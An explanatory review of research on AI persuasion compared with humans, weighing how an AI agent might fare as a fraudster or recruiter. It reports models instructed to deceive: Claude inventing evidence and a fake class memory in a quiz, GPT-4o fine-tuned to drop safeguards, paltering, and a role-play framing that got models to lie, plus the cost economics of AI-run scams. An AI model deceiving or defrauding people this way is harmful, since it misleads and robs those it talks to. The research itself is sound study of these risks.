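# AI as fraudster and recruiter, and the evidence on AI persuasion compared with humans

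## The question and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion occurs when an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions by communicating with them. The systems discussed here are language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which are trained on text and can write and converse. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people discuss a policy or a charity with a model and report their views before and after. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that the strongest models are now more persuasive in text conversation than skilled humans, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

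An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, browsers and accounts. If an agent used persuasion to defraud people or recruit them to a cause, would it do much better than a skilled human? And would doing better bring large gains to the agent or whoever runs it? An agent could be much more persuasive than a human and still gain little from it.

Much of the attention to the matter goes back to a forecast. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, with possibly "very strange outcomes". Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, carried it to the readers of Fox News a week later. The forecast concerns ability only and is silent on what the ability would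 earn. It also leaves "superhuman" without a yardstick. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, supplies a crude one, with tiers for the median person, the median professional at a given task, the best humans alive, and anything meaningfully better than those. Beating a typical salesman is a long way short of the top tier. (Altman's own worry has since shifted somewhat. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more concerned about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover. Fraud and recruitment are the deliberate kind.)

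The fraudster and the recruiter need much the same skill. Each has to get a stranger's attention, win some trust, and bring that person to do something they would not otherwise have done. But the fraudster needs a payment that can't be reversed, while the recruiter needs continued cooperation. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, an analysis of the economics of online fraud, Herley (2012) counts an attacker who steals banking passwords but cannot irreversibly move the money as having failed. Once the transfer is final, the victim's regret doesn't affect the fraudster, whereas the recruiter loses a recruit who thinks better of it the following week. So a change of mind that lasts an hour could be enough for a quick fraud but nearly useless to a movement. Some frauds fall in between. A romance-baiting scam, for example, builds a relationship over weeks before it draws the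 victim into a fake investment.

### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Authors define persuasion differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, define it as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. They treat manipulation as persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits persuasion to giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and excludes manipulation. Linch defines persuasion more broadly than Simon, including relationship-building, capturing attention and even inventing new ideologies.

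In the wide sense, persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether the reasons given are true or false. This sense suits fraud and recruitment better because a recruiter may say many true things. Honest and manipulative influence are also hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) concede in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

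Social engineering is a computer security term for manipulation that deceives people into giving up access, information or money. Spear phishing, a common form, means writing fraudulent messages for one particular recipient.

Studies usually measure persuasion by how much a participant's rating changes, which does not show whether the argument that changed it was true or false. Akbulut and colleagues gave their models covert goals and, in some conditions, instructions to manipulate. They call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because both honest and manipulative passages may have contributed to it.

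### A persuasion experiment, step by step

Hackenburg and colleagues used a fairly standard design for their contest between models and expert persuaders. A persuadee, the person whose opinion the researchers measure, reads a policy stance and rates their agreement on three items from 0 to 100, which are averaged into one score. Software then randomly assigns the persuadee to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control group. The persuadee and persuader exchange typed messages for two to ten turns, typically for about 14 minutes, and nobody tells the persuadee whether the partner is a person or a machine. Afterwards the persuadee rates the same stance again. People in the control group answer the same questions before and after chatting with a model about a neutral, non-political topic.

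Random assignment is there so that the groups differ only by chance before the conversation starts. If people could pick their partner, the ones who chose the AI might be the ones already inclined to listen to it. The control group deals with another problem, which is that answers drift. Some people give a different number the second time merely because they have had longer to think, or because they feel they ought to have learned something. The neutral chat should produce the same drift, and subtracting it leaves the part that the persuasion caused:

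effect = average second rating of the persuaded group − average second rating of the control group

The researchers fit a statistical model that also adjusts for each person's first rating, the issue, and how many such conversations the person has already had. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, filing them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

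The meaning of a persuasion result depends on what the control group receives. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards slanted towards one side, so their study measures how much a conversation with a model adds to reading one-sided material. This is a harder test than a comparison with a chat about nothing in particular, and effects from the two kinds of study should not be treated as equivalent.

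Some evaluations ask raters how persuasive a text seems, without measuring its effect on the people it is meant to persuade. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that perceived and actual effectiveness rarely go together, and they fault OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model on this ground. The objection seems right, since a text can impress a rater without changing anyone's mind.

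### What a 10-point effect means

Researchers report the result in percentage points. The largest study of the kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Simon puts its average effect at around 10 points. This does not mean that one person in ten changed sides, as an example with invented numbers shows.

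In a hypothetical example, each group has 100 people, of whom 60 oppose a policy and rate it at 20, while 40 support it and rate it at 70. A rating above 50 counts as support. The table shows the control group and two ways a persuaded group might respond.

| Group (invented numbers) | The 60 opponents | The 40 supporters | Average before | Average after | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
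| Control | all go from 20 to 22 | all go from 70 to 72 | 40 | 42 | 0 |
| Persuaded, everyone shifts a little | all go from 20 to 32 | all go from 70 to 82 | 40 | 52 | 0 |
| Persuaded, a few shift a lot | 20 people go to 72, the other 40 to 22 | all go from 70 to 72 | 40 | 52 | 20 |

Both persuaded groups rose by 12 points. The control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the effect in both cases is 52 − 42 = 10 points. But nobody in one group changed sides, while a third of the opponents in the other did. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to a recruiter.

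Better studies therefore also report how many people change sides. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a "flip", in which someone passes 50 in the direction the model was pushing, from a strengthening of a view the person already held. In the contest with expert persuaders, 48% of the people who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking to the AI. That figure includes anyone who would have changed sides anyway.

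Confusingly, some authors use percentage points for a share of people. Chen and colleagues report that support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 points. They sorted every answer into "supports" or "does not", so the figure means about 13 more supporters per hundred people.

### Opinions, actions and time

Studies of persuasion can measure attitudes, which are what people report thinking, or behaviour, which is what they do. A fraudster profits only if the victim acts. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger effects on attitudes come with larger effects on behaviour, using real petitions that people had to sign with their name and email address. Conversations with a model raised signing by an average of 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments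 and 19.7 in the second. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinion had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05), though 15 conditions are too few to rule out a moderate link. Ranking persuaders by how far they shift opinions may therefore be a poor guide to which of them would make the best fraudster.

Researchers can't ethically defraud their participants, so the stakes in their experiments are small. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, asked American participants whether they would give up part of a $3 bonus for a cause. Such designs can't show whether someone who gives up a dollar in a study would also give up their savings.

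In most experiments, participants give their second rating within minutes of the conversation. When Chen and colleagues asked again five weeks later, the rise of about 13 points had shrunk to about 5. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This decay should matter far more to a recruiter, who needs continued cooperation, than to a fraudster, who needs the victim persuaded only long enough to pay.

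Older studies often showed people one written argument, whereas newer ones let them reply. According to Simon, conversation in the 707-issue study was 41% to 52% more effective than a static message, depending on the model. Results from single messages probably understate how persuasive an agent could be over a correspondence, and most fraud beyond the crudest phishing involves one.

### From skill to gain

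Persuading people who are already listening is one link in a longer chain. A simple way to write the chain down is as a product:

gain = (people reached × share who reply × share persuaded × value from each) − costs

To use invented numbers again, suppose an agent writes to 100,000 people and 2% reply, giving it 2,000 conversations. If 5% of those end in a payment of $500, it takes in $50,000, and after $10,000 of costs it keeps $40,000. If a more persuasive agent got payments from 10% of its conversations, it would take in $100,000. But if the share who reply also fell from 2% to 1%, perhaps because people had grown wary of strangers' messages, it would take in only $50,000, the same as the first agent.

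Most experiments measure only the share persuaded. Researchers pay people to take part, which fixes the number reached and makes nearly everyone reply. Chen and colleagues describe this gap using an older idea from political science, that a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. They tested the receiving step with advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a chat with their bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Researchers disagree about how much of AI's persuasive skill in the laboratory carries over to the outside world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, thinks very little does.

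A 10-point effect also can't go into the formula as "10% persuaded". As the table showed, an effect of that size can occur without anyone changing sides, let alone paying. The formula requires the share of people who act, which has to come from experiments on behaviour.

Costs deserve as much attention as skill. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) write in *Spamalytics* that spam is profitable when the conversion rate times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of delivery. They took over part of a working spam network to measure the conversion rate, and almost 350 million emails produced 28 sales, according to a passage from the paper quoted in SitePoint's *Spam ROI*. They also cite a retail delivery price of just under $80 per million messages. At that price, each sale would have cost close to $1,000 because so few recipients bought anything.

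The larger cost in fraud by conversation is the fraudster's time. In Herley's model, a share d of the population is viable, meaning that attacking them yields a net gain G, and every attack on anyone else wastes a cost C. Attacking everyone is profitable only if d × G > (1 − d) × C, or equivalently d > C / (G + C). If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in 99 times what a failure costs just to break even. If an AI agent held the conversations at a hundredth of the cost, with no more skill than the human it replaced, the break-even share would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. (Chen and colleagues paid around five cents per conversation for the model in their 2025 study.) Lower costs alone could therefore produce large gains for fraudsters, so such gains would not by themselves be evidence of superhuman persuasion.

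The terms of the product also depend on one another. Herley argues that scammers tell an absurd story about West African riches because it puts off everyone except the most gullible, which spares them long conversations with people who would never pay. They accept a tiny share of replies in exchange for persuading a high share of those who reply. If conversations cost almost nothing, scammers have much less need for that filter. An AI agent could open with a plausible story and spend hours on people who doubt it, and a better persuader would have more room to make a difference with those people.

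## AI conversations that weaken or strengthen conspiracy beliefs

Before 2024, researchers had little success in talking people out of conspiracy theories. A popular explanation was that such beliefs satisfy a need for certainty or control, which gives believers a motive to dismiss counterevidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that standard rebuttals missed what had convinced each believer. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and each may know more about it than whoever is arguing with them. A language model can draw on information about almost every theory, so it can answer each person's own reasons.

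Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50. They then gave the model the theory, the person's reasons and the rating, and instructed it to argue the person out of the belief. The participant and the model exchanged three rounds of messages over 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as firefighters or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

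Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes an exchange between an AI model and a woman who was completely certain that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. She cited the collapse of World Trade Center Building 7, President Bush's lack of reaction to the news, and the fact that burning jet fuel can't melt steel. The model answered that debris from the Twin Towers had brought down Building 7, that Bush was sitting in front of a class of children, and that steel loses about half its strength at the temperature of burning jet fuel, even though it doesn't melt. Her confidence fell to 40%.

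Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The widely reported figure of about 20% is a relative drop. For example, someone who goes from 80 to 64 has lost 16 points, or 20% of their original confidence. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who debated the model ended up below the midpoint, meaning they no longer believed, against 2.4% of the control group. Most of the people who debated the model still believed afterward, but with less confidence.

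The average drop in belief also held when the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Even if everyone who ignored the follow-up had returned to their starting point, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. In the later contest with expert persuaders, the changes in political opinion did fade, though over five to ten months. The effect on conspiracy belief was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

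These results don't show that a model persuades better than a person, because the 2024 study had no human persuader. It compared a model that tried to persuade people with one that made small talk. A well-read friend might have done as well in the same eight minutes. Two years later, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with skilled humans on policy questions and charitable giving.

The participants were also paid to complete the conversation. The researchers put a public version of their chatbot online, and Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, studied how people used it. Most visitors left without finishing a conversation. Of those who finished and shared their data, 61% came out less certain of their theory, 23% unchanged and 17% more certain. These users were far from typical conspiracy believers (68% leaned Democratic, and more held doctorates than had only a high school education).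 The figures are only a rough check on the experiment, because there was no control group and a fair number of the users were probably trolls.

### The error in the data

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice warning readers of a possible problem while the editors look into it. Phelan describes two faults in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The analysis code had not applied the rules for excluding participants as the article described, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Such faults can create or hide an effect. The researchers rebuilt the analysis from the raw data and told the journal that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and size.

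They published the corrected data on 29 September 2026, in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The first experiment now has 748 screened participants instead of 774, and the main analyses cover 2,044 people, where the original abstract had 2,190. The revised abstract still puts the drop at about 20% and its duration at two months or more. (The 16.8 and 12.3 points are the original article's figures.)

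Better evidence comes from researchers who collected their own data, because a splicing error in one dataset can't affect another. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### What does the persuading

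For *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. In some, they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or asked them to treat the exchange as a debate. In others, the model kept its answers short, or offered information without trying to persuade. The effect persisted in all of these versions and disappeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade without presenting counterevidence. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, the model then used other appeals, such as pointing to the harm that the belief does to others.

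Each of the eight versions had only about 160 people, which may have been too few to detect a small effect without facts. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model persuades people through flattery or some hidden psychological technique. In the 2024 experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true, and the few participants who named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, did not lose confidence in it.

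In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people give way more easily to an AI, perhaps because it has no stake in the argument and they don't lose face. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but GPT-4o wrote the messages in both cases. Belief in conspiracies fell by 10 points, or about 12%, and what participants were told made no significant difference. The researchers think a human expert who could produce the same facts as calmly would do equally well, though they doubt that many people could.

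*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a different result for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants' belief fell by about 8 points relative to a control group when they knew they were debating an AI, and by about 14 when they thought they were debating a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The model worked from the same prompt in both cases, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral. The gap may be exaggerated because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and these people may have been harder to persuade in general. Still, neither study suggests that a fraudster would benefit from admitting to using a machine, and the second suggests that hiding it could help.

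### Arguing for the conspiracy

If AI persuades people with facts, it should be less persuasive when defending a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. According to the researchers' own automated check, about nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments were false.

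The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to drop its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when this model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these changes was not statistically significant. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, argued for the theory just as readily and was about as persuasive. There was no control group without persuasion, so these figures are before-and-after changes, but beliefs in the earlier studies' control groups had barely changed.

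The table gives Costello and colleagues' results for six of the seven set-ups. A claim counts as false if another model with web access scored it below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for (points) | Change in belief, arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
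| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The earlier finding about facts needs a qualification, because people are persuaded by specific claims that look like facts, and hardly anyone can check them during a conversation. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it, and they saw the two models as about equally unbiased. Pooled over all four experiments, however, the model arguing against the conspiracy got the better ratings. Making more false claims also did not reliably make a model more persuasive. Of the three newer models, Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least.

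Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced how much it strengthened conspiracy beliefs by about two-thirds, but barely reduced how much it weakened them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't make the case it had been told to make, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did make the case, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's. It persuaded people by paltering, which means misleading them with true statements, for instance by stressing a suspicious detail and leaving out its innocent explanation. A fraudster could use the same method, and a filter that looks for false claims would miss it.

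A dishonest user also doesn't need much technical skill. Plain instructions were enough to get GPT-4o, and later Claude, Gemini and Grok, to promote a conspiracy theory. But GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to convince. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable system that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories. Because users choose the model, this protects people only if other developers do the same.

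Everyone in these experiments started out undecided, which limits what the results can show about fraud and recruitment. The 2024 study showed a model weakening firm beliefs with true information, but no comparable study shows a model persuading firm sceptics of a falsehood. Very large shifts were also rarer in the dishonest direction. In the first experiment, 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards the conspiracy, while 16% moved that far away from it. The lack of evidence on sceptics may not matter much for fraud, since most people have no settled view of an investment they have never heard of. But getting them to hand over their savings could require the kind of large shift that falsehoods produced less often.

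The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a fresh model corrected the first model's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction. But the correcting model had the whole transcript, including the instructions to deceive, and it started within minutes. Few fraud victims get such help before they lose their money. The results also can't show how long an uncorrected false belief would last, because ethics required the researchers to correct everyone straight away.

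The most discouraging result for a recruiter is that AI may persuade people of a conspiracy theory without getting them to support it publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude argued for one, belief rose by 23 points, but the share who would post in support rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.057). That share rose by 8.5 percentage points with Grok and showed no clear change with Gemini. Costello and colleagues think participants were more careful about posting because spreading a dubious claim can damage a person's reputation.

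## A paid quiz in which models and people argue for true and false answers

The conspiracy experiments did not show whether a model persuades better than a person. Early studies comparing the two found little difference on average. One was Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024. Its researchers picked 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and prepared a claim for each side. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, and the most persuasive author could win a bonus. Several of the company's Claude models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument.

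The human arguments moved readers most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. The researchers used four prompts, and the most persuasive one let the model make up facts, statistics and sources. Each model's score is an average over all four, so it understates how persuasive the model could be when allowed to make things up. The shifts were small, with most readers moving by one point or not at all.

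Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared models directly with people. The studies used different scales, so the researchers divided each difference by the spread of individual scores:

g = (average for models − average for humans) / standard deviation

The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. By convention, even 0.2 counts as small. But results varied widely between studies, and chance could not account for about three-quarters of that variation. The researchers tested whether the model, the topic, or the use of a conversation rather than a single message explained the differences. None of these factors was statistically significant when tested alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, with conversations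 doing better than single messages.

The 82% figure is somewhat doubtful because the combined analysis estimates six numbers from only twelve results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuade better than GPT-4 when topic and format are held constant, which is hard to believe. The finding of parity is more reliable, but it mostly describes old systems doing a limited task. Seven of the twelve results came from single messages, and five came from the GPT-3 family.

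### The quiz and the pay

One of the seven pooled studies found a clear advantage for the model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into the right answer or the wrong one. Because the answers could be checked, the researchers could count mistakes instead of relying on what people said they believed.

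The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans in February 2025 and randomly assigned each to be a quiz taker or a persuader. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone as a control group. Half of the rest had a human persuader, and half had Claude.

Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some were trivia, such as whether Ederle is the last name of the first man to swim the English Channel (it isn't; Gertrude Ederle was the first woman to do so). Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as which civilisation lacked a written language, the Incas or the "Shiamesh". The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than it was that day.

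Persuaders saw the correct answer (or, for forecasts, the recent trend) and a private instruction to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The software chose the instruction at random for each question, so the same partner could be honest on one question and dishonest on the next. The chat lasted two to three minutes per question, and each side had to send at least two messages. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The rules banned web searches.

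Everyone received £5 for about half an hour's work. Bonuses of £10 went to the 50 most persuasive of roughly 350 persuaders, the 50 most accurate of roughly 700 quiz takers with partners, and the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. These were modest incentives, but they rewarded both persuasion and accuracy. In Anthropic's study, only the writers were rewarded for doing well, and the readers had no reason to care whether an argument was true.

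The researchers told Claude that the quiz was a role-playing game, that its partner had consented, and that it could lie. They also told it to write casually, make occasional typos, and never admit to arguing for a wrong answer. In one chat, Claude had to persuade someone that Darwin's ship was not the Beagle. It wrote that the ship was HMS Endeavour and added, "i remember studying this in my history of science class". A human persuader with the same task called the ship the Terrier and claimed to have read all the letters between Darwin and the captain.

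### Claude's advantage was larger for false answers

The table shows how often quiz takers gave the answer their partner was arguing for, and how often they were correct. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right.

| Partner's task | Partner | Answers that went the partner's way | Correct answers | Difference from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the right answer | Claude | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 |
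| Argue for the right answer | Human | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Argue for the wrong answer | Claude | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Argue for the wrong answer | Human | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 |

(For forecasts, the researchers judged whether an answer went the partner's way by the recent trend, and whether it was correct by what later happened. The two columns of percentages therefore don't match exactly.)

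Claude did better than the human persuaders, by 3.5 points when arguing for right answers and 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones. When the researchers dropped 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, the advantage in arguing for right answers fell to 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The advantage in arguing for wrong answers was still almost 10 points.

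The 45.7% overstates how many people Claude deceived, because people working alone already got about 30% of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Out of every 100 answers, a solo quiz taker would get about 70 right, and Claude's false arguments made 15 of those wrong, or roughly one in five. The human persuaders' false arguments made about one in nine wrong. Claude's true arguments corrected about 12 of the 30 answers that would have been wrong, or two in five. So Claude's false arguments did about twice as much damage as the humans' did, but its true arguments changed a larger share of the answers they could affect than its false ones did.

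Quiz takers with Claude were also more confident, averaging 78.9%, against 75.3% for those with a human partner and 66.5% for those working alone. Since true and false arguments came in roughly equal numbers, the Claude group's overall accuracy works out to about 69%, no better than that of people working alone.

It is less clear how much money the false arguments cost quiz takers. The first version of Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) linked the drop in accuracy to lower earnings. But each wrong answer only reduced a quiz taker's chance of a £10 bonus, and the researchers awarded 50 bonuses to quiz takers with partners however many mistakes they made. False arguments could therefore change who won but not how much the group earned. Every quiz taker also heard both true and false arguments, so nobody's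 pay shows the effect of the false ones alone. The researchers give no earnings figures.

### The advantage shrank during the quiz

On the first question, quiz takers went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human partner. The gap then narrowed by about one point per question, which would leave a gap of about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start.

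The decline came from the false arguments, since people followed Claude's true ones as readily at the end as at the beginning. Quiz takers who had resisted one of Claude's false arguments were much less likely to follow Claude afterwards, whereas resisting a human's false argument had no such effect. Believing that their partner was an AI does not seem to explain this. About 91% of Claude's partners recognised it as an AI, but 51% of the people with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied about as much as those who correctly guessed that their partner was human. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore tentatively blame Claude's style, which was also more repetitive than the humans', though they caution that this comparison involved few people.

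A second experiment replaced Claude with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. In it, 374 people took the quiz with the model and 185 took it alone. Questions on finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. One was whether gold had grown faster than the S&P 500 over the past century, which it hadn't. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones.

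The DeepSeek experiment had no new human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using only the kinds of question that both quizzes contained. Quiz takers gave the wrong answer 34.7% of the time when DeepSeek argued for it and 28.2% of the time when a human did. DeepSeek had no significant advantage when arguing for right answers (91.9% against 89.8%). This comparison is weaker evidence than the first experiment because quiz takers weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human. Still, both models did better than people at arguing for wrong answers, though the evidence that they are also better at arguing for right ones is weak.

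### Did conviction make the difference?

Schoenegger and colleagues think the models' advantage may have come from expressing more conviction. The models used far more maximizers, such as "absolutely" and "completely", while the humans used hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", about 40% more often. Earlier research found that people tend to assume that confident speakers are knowledgeable.

The researchers tested this idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups is explained by a third factor. Maximizers accounted for a significant part of Claude's advantage. Message length seemed to account for some of it when tested alone, but not once the analysis included the other features of the text. Emotional content had no significant effect.

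Conviction would also fit the decline over the quiz, because a speaker who is emphatic about something the listener knows to be false loses credibility. But the evidence for it is only suggestive. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they didn't randomly assign persuaders to be more or less emphatic. Someone who writes "maybe" while defending a wrong answer might be reluctant to lie or have run out of things to say, and either could explain why the quiz taker wasn't convinced. The list of maximizers is also short, at eight words, and one of them, "ultimately", doesn't necessarily show conviction.

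It is also hard to separate the effect of conviction from the effect of writing more. Claude's messages averaged 29 words, compared with 13 for the humans', and the chat logs contain 9,027 messages from Claude and 3,538 from the humans. By those figures, Claude wrote more than five times as many words in the same time. In the later contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that markers of conviction did not account for the AI's lead.

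### From wrong answers to fraud

The quiz resembled fraud in several ways. Claude knew the truth, hid it, and invented evidence and personal experience to support a false answer. Its partners had a financial reason to resist and had been warned that the advice might be bad, a warning few fraud victims get. Claude's false arguments still lowered their accuracy about twice as much as a human's did.

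There are good reasons to doubt that the ratio would apply to fraud. A quiz taker has to choose one of two answers, so a slight doubt can be enough to change the choice, whereas the target of a fraud can do nothing, and usually does. Quiz takers also couldn't leave the chat or look anything up, and the most they could lose was a chance at £10. The human persuaders were ordinary survey participants with a few minutes per question, and an experienced con artist might have done much better.

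The lack of social pressure could have made persuasion easier or harder. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that changing one's mind about a trivia question has almost no social consequences, which probably made persuasion easier than it would be on a matter tied to someone's identity or friendships. But participants also risked nothing socially by distrusting an anonymous partner in a two-minute chat. A person who doubts an online lover risks insulting them and perhaps ending the relationship, and romance scams rely on the victim's reluctance to take that risk.

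The decline over ten questions is also little reassurance about fraud. Claude had to lie on about half the questions, often about things its partner already knew, and each lie gave the partner another chance to catch it. A fraudster can choose when to lie, so an agent running a romance-baiting scam could be truthful about almost everything for weeks before telling its one important lie, about the investment.

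The experiment is weak evidence of whether a model's safeguards would stop such a scheme. The researchers concluded that the safeguards had failed to keep the models from misleading people, but they had told Claude the task was a game with a consenting partner. This was close to the truth, since the quiz takers had agreed to take part and knew that the advice might be unhelpful. A model that agrees to bluff in a quiz might still refuse to help someone steal. However, a real fraudster could make the same claim, and the model would have little way to check.

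## What makes a model persuasive

The quiz could not show why Claude did better than the humans, because Claude differed from them in many ways at once. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the possible causes separately in their study of 707 political issues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person being persuaded, and assigned people to the combinations at random.

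The study consists of three experiments with British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time. Conversations averaged about nine minutes.

Reports of the study give different numbers of participants because some people took part more than once. The three experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. The usual figure of 76,977 is the sum of these, but it includes only 42,357 different people, going by their survey platform accounts. The researchers assigned people afresh each time, so the overlap shouldn't distort the comparisons within an experiment.

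The table shows how much each change added to a model's effect on opinion. A reward model, which appears in two rows, selects among a persuader's draft replies.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 | 2.9 | 48% |
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
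| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
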